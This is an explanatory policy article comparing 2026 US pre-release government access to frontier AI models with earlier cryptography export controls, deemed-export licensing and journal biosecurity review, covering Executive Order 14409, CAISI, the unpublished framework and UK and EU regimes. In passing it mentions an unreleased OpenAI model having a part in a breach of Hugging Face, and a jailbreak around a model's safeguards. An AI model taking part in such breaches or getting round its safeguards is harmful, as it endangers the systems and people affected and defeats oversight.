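# Pre-release government access to frontier AI models compared with cryptography export controls, deemed-export licensing and journal biosecurity review

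## What it means to review a technology before release

In a pre-release review, a government or some other body examines a piece of knowledge or software before its maker publishes or sells it. Reviewers look for ways others could use it to cause harm. Depending on their powers, they may then ask for changes, limit who receives it, or block its release. Since June 2026 the United States has asked companies that build frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) to let government agencies use the most capable ones before release. Governments and scientific journals had already reviewed encryption software, technical knowledge passing to foreign nationals, and papers on dangerous microbes for decades.

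### Dual-use technology

The technologies compared here are all dual-use. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the National Research Council's study of US cryptography policy, defines a dual-use item as one with both military and civilian applications. Biologists and AI policy analysts use the term more broadly, for anything with legitimate civil uses alongside military or harmful ones. The broader sense is more useful here.

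Encryption scrambles a message so that only the holder of a key can read it. A bank uses it to protect transfers, and a foreign army can use the same software to hide its orders. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) recounts the best-known case in biology, two manuscripts that described ways to make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. Health officials could use such findings to spot dangerous strains in the wild, but someone else could use them to make one. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help a thief break in. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens advanced models in this respect to sensors, lasers and avionics, which exporting countries already control.

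Almost any knowledge could conceivably be misused, so reviewers need a narrower category. Biologists use "dual-use research of concern". Science Editor's *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research* gives the standard definition, which covers research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply, with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" excludes most of biology. Because the definition depends on what can reasonably be expected, reviewers have to make a forecast, and two competent reviewers can disagree.

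Governments accept weak forecasts because publication cannot be undone. A court can punish someone who exploits a published software flaw, and the software company can fix it, but readers will still know about it. A release that was wrongly delayed can still go ahead later. This favours review before release, though delay also does harm, for example to a hospital that would have used the model to repair its network sooner. Withholding something also doesn't keep it secret for ever. According to the National Research Council, the intelligence officials who defended the cryptography controls expected strong encryption to spread eventually and wanted to slow it down.

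### Four regimes

Pre-release access means that a government body uses an AI model, for testing or for defence, before the developer releases it more widely. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The White House settled the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner still listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

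For most of the cold war and some years after it, US export controls classed encryption with weapons, and companies that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government communications, examined the products. At the end of 1996 most of this work passed to the Commerce Department under a rule that the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* describes.

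A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports for the Commerce Department, counts this as an export under *§ 734.13 Export*, even though nothing leaves the country. *Key Definitions*, a Boston College guide for university staff, explains that a demonstration, a spoken briefing or a site visit can be enough. The Commerce rules go by the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

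Journal biosecurity review is mostly private. Editors carry it out, and the US government's role is advisory, through the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In February 2003, 32 journal editors called on their colleagues to screen papers for material that could help someone make biological weapons (Park, *New standards for publication of sensitive research*). The American Society for Microbiology, whose 16 journals include the *Journal of Virology*, runs one of the better documented systems. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes a keyword search of every manuscript and a set of questions that human readers answer.

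The table lists the rules of each review system. The cryptography row describes the State Department system just before the 1996 transfer, and the journal row describes the microbiology society's system.

| Regime | Object of review | Trigger | Reviewer | Time | Powers | Appeal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access to AI models | Cyber capabilities of a model | NSA director finds that the model passes a classified threshold; the developer then chooses whether to give access | NSA director decides on the threshold; access goes to "the Federal Government", with no single agency specified | Access for up to 30 days before release to chosen partners | No power under the order to license or block a release | None under the order | Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) |
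| Cryptography export controls | Encryption products and related technical data | Any export of an item on the US Munitions List | State Department, with the NSA | No limit; usually a few weeks from formal application | Refusal, or limits on end use and resale; in practice, changes to the product | No independent appeal, no court review | National Research Council |
| Deemed-export licensing | Technology or source code | Planned release to a foreign national whose country requires a licence | BIS; the Defense, Energy and State Departments may also review | 90 days, with pauses | Approval, approval with conditions, refusal, later revocation | To a senior Commerce official, within 45 days | Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* |
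| Journal biosecurity review | Submitted manuscripts | A keyword match, or a concern raised by a reader | Editor-in-chief, sometimes a committee with present and former NSABB members | No legal limit | Revision or rejection, at that publisher only | No legal appeal; authors can try another journal | Gordon and colleagues |

BIS must decide a license application within 90 days or refer it to the President, and the applicant must wait until it decides. By contrast, agencies can have an AI model for at most 30 days before the developer's chosen partners get it. The agencies need not reach a conclusion within that time, and the developer can proceed without an answer from them.

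Official review times also leave out part of the wait. The NSA counted from the arrival of a formal application, while vendors included the months of earlier talks in which they learned what they would have to change. The 90-day clock at BIS stops when the applicant agrees to a delay, and while officials check the recipient's reliability or consult foreign governments.

Deemed-export licensing has the fullest appeal procedure of the four, though the Commerce Department decides the appeals itself. Before refusing a license, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must notify the applicant and give its reasons as far as national security allows. The applicant then has 20 days to reply. After a final refusal, the applicant can appeal to the department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security, whose decision is final under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*. If a case does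 reach court, the government may show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the other side.

Applicants under that procedure at least know which rule they are arguing about, but an AI developer may not. The NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer joins the scheme, and it need not disclose the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). In the same article, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects to "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

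The entry on powers in the AI row is accurate for the executive order, but the government can also use other laws. Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for specified exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and any access to them by foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff.

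### Measuring whether a review works

Screening effectiveness covers how many dangerous items a review catches, how many harmless ones it holds up, and whether stopping an item prevents the harm. A missed danger is a harmful item that reviewers let through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that they hold up. Substitution occurs when reviewers stop a dangerous item but the people they feared would misuse it get an equivalent elsewhere.

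False alarms outnumber real ones because dangerous items are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 manuscripts in 10,000 are dangerous, and that a screen catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Editors then have to read about 509 flagged papers, about 500 of them harmless. If they relax the screen to flag fewer papers, they risk missing some of the nine.

Missed dangers are harder to count because a reviewer who overlooks one has no record of it. Gordon and colleagues report that, as of February 2023, the microbiology society had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns. That record is equally consistent with a field that produces very few dangerous papers and with a screening process that misses them.

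Whether a controlled product has a substitute depends on who needs it. Export officials use the term "foreign availability" for the existence of an equivalent product outside the controlling country's reach. In the 1990s, American encryption controls did little to restrict the governments of the major powers, which wrote their own ciphers. The controls had some effect on foreign businesses, however. The National Research Council found very few foreign vendors selling ordinary office software that included encryption, and concluded that the controls had slowed the general use of encryption.

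A chilling effect is lawful work that people abandon, delay or alter because of a review or the fear of one. The council heard examples of all three. The prospect of licensing deterred some vendors from creating certain products. One American company wanted to use its own encryption software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials told it that approval would be a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later. Another company, fearing more restriction than the law imposed, stripped every cryptographic feature out of a product, including the exempt features for checking a user's identity. Companies that wanted looser controls had reason to tell such stories, and abandoned products leave little evidence, so the true total could be higher or lower than these accounts suggest.

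Capture means steering a review towards the interests of a firm, agency or political group and away from its public purpose. Capture by industry is the familiar form, in which large companies help write rules that they can meet but smaller rivals cannot. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, raises this worry about the White House framework, which the big AI companies had read while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. An early look is an advantage, but showing capture would take more, such as terms that favour those companies.

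A security agency can also capture a review and use it for its own ends. Many outside observers in the 1990s suspected that the government cleared encryption for export only if the NSA could easily break it. But protecting signals intelligence and influencing the commercial development of cryptography were official aims of those controls. Much of the NSA's influence therefore carried out the policy, and critics who called it capture were disputing the policy's purpose. If a review is meant to make software safer, the same agency would capture it by keeping flaws unrepaired so that it could exploit them.

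Politicians would capture a review if they used it to reward allies or punish critics, for instance by delaying a model because its maker had quarrelled with the government. Under the 2026 order, agencies design the framework in consultation with the White House chief of staff, among others. This gives political staff a chance to influence the design, which is a reason to watch decisions about particular companies, though it is not evidence of abuse.

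### What a developer can take back

The things under review differ in how much work it takes to use them after a mistaken release. Anyone who has seen a scientific paper or an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for a computation) can copy it. But the reader of a virology paper still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas a competent programmer can turn a published algorithm into a working program. Source code, the form of a program that people write and read, removes even that step. This is why licensing officials in the 1990s were more willing to relax controls on object code, the machine-readable form that is hard to modify, and why the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code.

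Papers are also hard to release to only some people. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes US policy since 1985 as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, when the NSABB first advised that only people with a proven need should see the full bird flu papers, no authority was able and willing to decide who those people were.

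A hosted model makes that middle course possible. It runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet without ever holding the model itself. The developer can therefore admit a few users first, as in the 2026 scheme, which gives chosen organisations, called "trusted partners", early access to powerful models. The developer can also switch the model off. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user in June 2026 after the Commerce Department's letter. The company argued that it had no narrower option because the order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Switching the model off stops only new requests. Users keep whatever code or advice they already have, and a thief who had copied the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, could keep running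 it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. A model is also harder to assess by reading than a paper or an algorithm. An expert can read a paper from end to end, but nobody can yet work out everything a model can do from its parameters, so reviewers have to run and test it. They test the version the developer gives them, but after release other people can train that version further, remove its safeguards and give it abilities it lacked during the review.

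## How governments get access to AI models before release in 2026

US agencies can examine an unreleased AI model in two ways. Since 2024, developers have signed testing agreements with the government's standards agency. Executive Order 14409 added a second framework, which officials finished in August 2026. Both are voluntary and involve the largest AI companies, but different agencies run them.

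### Testing agreements with the standards agency

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement standards for industry. In 2024 its AI Safety Institute, which resulted from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on evaluation methods.

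The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out some frontier developers. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five developers, not including Meta. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan.

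In September 2026 President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, and CAISI has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Because the evaluations are unclassified, the center could in principle publish the results.

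In practice, CAISI now publishes much less. On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction was a pause while agencies carried out the president's order, and CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Senator Ted Budd responded on 26 June with *CAISI Letter* (2026), which asked the National Cyber Director and the White House science policy director to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's earlier reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

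Budd was reacting to the Journal's story, so his letter does not confirm it. Firmer evidence came on 8 November, when the Associated Press independently reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

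CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely, however. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released after the June order, and a draft guide to evaluation that is open for comment until February 2027. Z.ai published the parameters of both models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them. Outsiders can learn nothing from these assessments about the unreleased American models that developers hand over in confidence.

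### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order gave the second route mainly to other agencies. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to design it, until 1 August. NIST has only a consulting role. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's reporting, some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did.

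Section 3 is an instruction to officials, who must build a process that developers may use. It places no duties on the companies themselves.

The process begins with the developer, who can ask the government while a model is still under development whether it counts as a covered frontier model, the order's term for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers want the answer early because it determines whether they need to leave time for government access before launch.

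To answer the request, officials need the model's score on the classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the definition, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Keeping the benchmark secret is useful because a developer who knew the tasks and the threshold could train a model to score just below it.

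The director of the NSA then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The wording is not entirely clear about what the director determines. Read literally, it refers to the threshold, but Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes it to mean that the NSA also decides which models meet the threshold. This reading is more practical, because somebody has to apply the threshold to each model and the order assigns that job to nobody else.

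If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which, in the order's words, developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, the first of several, and that the general public gets the model later. Many news reports instead described the 30 days as a month's access before public release. Washington Technology called it "pre-public access", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described previews before release to the public.

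If a developer gives agencies a model on 1 March and plans to admit its other partners on 31 March, it could launch the model publicly in April, in September or never, because the order has no rule on public launch. Anthropic had already released its Mythos model in stages, first to a limited group of organisations that looked for security flaws and later, with more safeguards, to the public. The wait before a public launch can therefore be much longer than 30 days. It can also be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and a developer could offer a week. If a developer skips the partner stage, the order does not specify when the period ends.

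An earlier draft of the order would have allowed much more time. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, gives the May draft's limit as 90 days and reports that some in industry had wanted 14. The one other notable change BGR found was that the signed order has the agencies consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director, instead of consulting the director directly. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the signed order "practically the same document".

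Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, but section 3 of the order gives no criteria for choosing them and no procedure for cases where the two sides disagree. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and banking that other services depend on. Another part of the order says officials should help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. The reasoning is that an organisation with early access can find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable tool. The order also set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies confirm software flaws and distribute fixes.

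The agencies are also customers, so one that receives a model for testing may want it for its own operations. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but left the framework to supply them. Without a limit on use, an agency could use the model for ordinary work during the month of testing, while nobody else has it.

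Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security argues that this conceded little, because the president could lawfully create such a requirement only under an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, such as the export controls behind the June letter to Anthropic.

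According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. Developers who join may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. They also have to trust the government's security, since federal systems holding sensitive details of several frontier models would be an attractive target for spies.

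### The unpublished August framework

The government began influencing who received new models before it had finished the framework. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. The arrangement resembles the order's trusted-partner step, but the rules for that step were still more than a month away.

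On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and officials were talking to many more companies. The next day White House staff went through the document with industry representatives. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration would show the details only to companies in the process. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The table separates the order's terms from the parts that rest on unnamed sources or other press reports.

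| Point | What is known or reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of access | Up to 30 days | The order |
| Threshold for coverage | Classified | The order |
| Publication | The White House does not plan to release the framework | Three unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks | Press reports, summarised by Nolan |
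| Meaning of those terms | No clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" | One unnamed person familiar with the briefing, in Nolan |
| Open-weight models | Apparently left out | Unnamed sources, in Nolan |
| Version to submit | As close as possible to the version for launch | Press reports, summarised by Nolan |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Nolan, without a named source |
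| Storage and logging | High-security environments, with detailed records of access | Press reports, summarised by Nolan |
| Staff access | Limits on employees' use of the model during the review | An Axios report, quoted by Nolan |

If these accounts are right, the framework and the order cover different sets of models. The order selects models by cyber capability alone, whether or not the developer publishes their parameters. The framework reportedly covers national security risks more generally, which could include biology, but only for closed models, whose developers don't publish the parameters.

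The most consequential reported term is the exclusion of open-weight models. Axios reported that officials discussed these models at the August meetings, but its sources gave no details. Nolan observes that the exclusion removes from review the models that most worry Washington, the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies were unlikely to volunteer anyway, but American developers of open-weight models could take part, and some do not know whether they are allowed to. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so only testing it beforehand could keep its dangerous capabilities out of circulation.

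The request for nearly finished models involves a trade-off. Developers change a model's behaviour and safeguards until shortly before launch, so test results from an early version may not apply to the released one. Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves the developer little time to fix what the testers find.

The reported limits on staff are harder to interpret because it is unclear whose employees are meant in the phrase that Nolan quotes from Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes it to mean the developer's. On that reading, the framework would cover internal deployment, the use of an unreleased model inside the company that made it, which earlier proposals for AI oversight often missed. Internal deployment carries real risk, as an unreleased OpenAI model had a part in the summer's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.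 The limits would also be a significant burden on the developer, whose engineers might lose the use of their best model for up to a month. If the phrase refers to government employees, the limits are an ordinary precaution against leaks and do not address internal deployment.

The White House has not justified the secrecy in detail. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and the official who spoke to Axios said only that the administration did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that some test details could help attackers and should stay classified, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model. Stan reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for publication. Companies outside the meetings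 have a practical reason to want this too, because they cannot tell whether the models they are building will qualify. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since Conner wrote about it in October.

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies carry out these checks on themselves, and Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

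Little is public about how US agencies reviewed the autumn's major models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But SecureBio, a private tester that assesses biological risks, gives a full timetable of its own work in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026). It received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and got updated versions close to the launch configuration on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

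First access came 22 days before public release, well within the order's limit. Because SecureBio started on an early version, OpenAI had time to correct a weakness in the safeguards and send back a new version for testing. A government review that began only with a nearly finished model would leave less time for corrections and retesting. The timetable shows that a specialist team can do useful work in three weeks, at least on one kind of risk and with the developer's help. It is not evidence about the government's review, which may have run at the same time, earlier or not at all.

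### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release, also voluntarily. It worked closely with its American counterpart from early on, and the two jointly tested unreleased models. AISI offered American developers a second government's opinion, from a team with much more funding than its American counterpart.

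In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the story to Politico, which reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and gave as another reason "Because they're American companies". The official described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model.

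Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Anthropic's announcement said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the government to reach more partners at home and abroad. The request may not have been the only reason AISI lacked access, because the government had used export controls earlier in the year to keep Anthropic's models from foreign nationals.

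The request sets the order of testing and does not ban sharing. It fits the text of Executive Order 14409, under which the government sees a model before "other trusted partners" do. According to Axios, it was still unclear in August whether a foreign government could be one of those partners. But AISI could lose most of its usefulness as a pre-release tester if it goes second. If US agencies take the full 30 days and the developer launches soon afterwards, British testers would have only a few days with the model before release, or no access until then.

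AISI still has some special access. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), for which its staff ran OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot do that, so AISI must have had a special arrangement. The results came out two weeks after GPT-6.2's public release and do not show whether AISI had the model before then.

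The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets binding requirements for the most powerful models, including safety testing and incident reporting (CGTN, 2026). Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for "systemic risk", which depends partly on the computation used in training. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. The AI Office can also ask for technical documentation. A European official may therefore learn about a model before its release and have a legal right to information that an American official can only request. But these duties do not require developers to submit every such model for government testing before launch.

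## Three views of what pre-release access should be

Americans disagree about whether their government should have more power over AI developers, as European officials do, or less. Supporters of the 2026 scheme think security agencies should examine models by agreement with the companies. One group of critics, many of them libertarians, sees the scheme as a licensing system that no law authorizes. Another group wants to keep the review but publish its rules, put a civilian agency in charge and make it legally binding. Several participants agree with parts of more than one view.

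### Voluntary access run by security agencies

In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet published on the day of the order, the White House argued that because American companies lead the world in AI, the government should work with them and avoid the "top-down" regulation of the Biden years. But it also argued that more capable models create security problems that companies and agencies have to handle together.

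A developer understands its model better than the government does, but intelligence agencies know more about the foreign groups that break into American networks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, now criticises the scheme in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Even so, he accepts in *What Should Be Done* that government has most of the knowledge on some relevant subjects, such as foreign hackers who target AI companies. He wants the agencies to keep working closely with developers on these threats.

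That knowledge is also a reason to keep the tests secret, because a good test of cyber skill resembles a real attack.

The most concrete argument for early access is that it gives defenders a head start. Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in the software that runs water pumps. An attacker needs only one utility that still has the flaw, while defenders have to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything and install it everywhere. If both sides got the model at the same time, the attacker would probably finish first. The order's clearinghouse also lets defenders share what they find. The fact sheet promises a search for more cybersecurity funding and staff, and tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or steal data. On paper, the compulsory parts of the policy fall on federal agencies and criminals, and developers remain free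 to refuse to give early access.

Ball's *Leviathan Waking*, in Hyperdimensional, quotes two officials whose remarks support different conclusions in this argument. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, said the country had a "cyber" problem and not a "Mythos" problem, because other companies would soon have models as capable as Anthropic's. That supports a standing arrangement with every leading developer over emergency talks with one. David Sacks praised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 broadly, calling it perhaps "the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use". His point is a problem for a scheme limited to chosen partners, because a small utility that isn't on the list gets no head start and has to wait for others to make repairs.

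Supporters can point to a fair amount of cooperation in the scheme's first two months. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before letting them return to the market, and worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Google's case is the best evidence of willing participation, because Anthropic was responding to an export order and OpenAI reportedly to pressure.

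In September the same approach produced the accord on internal controls and audits, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the accord as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

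The developers are less committed to a purely voluntary system than their participation suggests. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a proposal for federal law on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* holds, in substance, that representative government should make decisions about frontier risks, rather than private companies acting alone, and calls for transparency, public accountability and independent oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the modest measures his company has backed so far, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, "are not enough". Both companies take part in the current scheme, but because it is the only one on offer, their participation is weak evidence that they think it is the right one.

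The fact sheet names none of the earlier regimes as a model, but the scheme shares features with two of them. The NSA supplies the technical judgment, as it did in the cryptography reviews, and participation is voluntary, as it was for the journal editors who agreed in 2003 to screen papers. An administration official could fairly say that the scheme uses the NSA's expertise without the export licence that used to give the agency's opinion force.

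### Licensing in disguise

Ball thinks a licensing system exists in practice. When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would create one, and ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. In *Leviathan Waking* he explains the episode with an imaginary country that has no drug regulator. Its government invites drug companies to share their safety data and insists that this is voluntary. One company declines and sells a drug that can save millions of people. A few patients are hospitalised, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without explaining what the company must do to get the ban lifted.

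Anthropic had released Fable with strict safeguards, and officials then learned of a jailbreak, a way around some of them. The voluntary process did not yet exist, and the order disclaimed any power to require permission. Ball concludes that every leading developer now needs "an explicit green light from the government", whatever the order provides. He also puts some of the blame on Anthropic, which he thinks was naive to release the model without more caution when it was already in a bitter dispute with the Department of War.

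He objects above all to the absence of known requirements. In late June he argued that the administration did not know what would make it comfortable with a broad release, so it would refuse every developer's request until somebody wrote a standard. That prediction was too strong, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 within two weeks, before officials had finished the framework. His objection still holds, though, since outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI had to do to launch or whether the next company would have to do the same.

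Ball does not oppose regulation as such, and he thinks an actual drug regulator would be better in one respect. The US Food and Drug Administration can reject a drug only on grounds limited by statute. It has to explain in writing what is wrong, and the company can appeal inside the agency and then in court. The White House officials who assessed the Fable jailbreak had little time, little technical background and a low opinion of the company. Ball thinks elected politicians are good at deciding questions of fairness, such as whether a company may secretly degrade its answers to some users, but bad at judging how severe a jailbreak is.

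Delay also harms developers, who earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so losing a week matters. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and Ball warns that a narrow list of permitted customers could leave those centres without enough demand. He also argues that release helps safety, because engineers learn which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use a model. He fears that if only the government and a few large companies have the best systems, they will use them in ways the public cannot see.

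Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts more weight on political favouritism. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he says the administration's first priority seems to have become "taking down Anthropic", and worries about "politically unfavored actors". Thierer has also criticised Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his complaint that the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". But according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that even readers who dislike Anthropic's strategy should object to the escalation.

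Nolan reports that by August Thierer was calling the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicting that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The comparison works only if the June export order counts as part of the scheme, since the framework itself imposes no obligations. Many critics do count it. The Cato Institute (2026) expects any pre-approval system to punish companies that the government dislikes, and sees a particular danger in AI because people use it to create speech. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, describes companies that are nominally free to release models but must satisfy "standards devised in secret". The criticism is not limited to opponents of regulation. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, also calls the framework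 voluntary "in name only".

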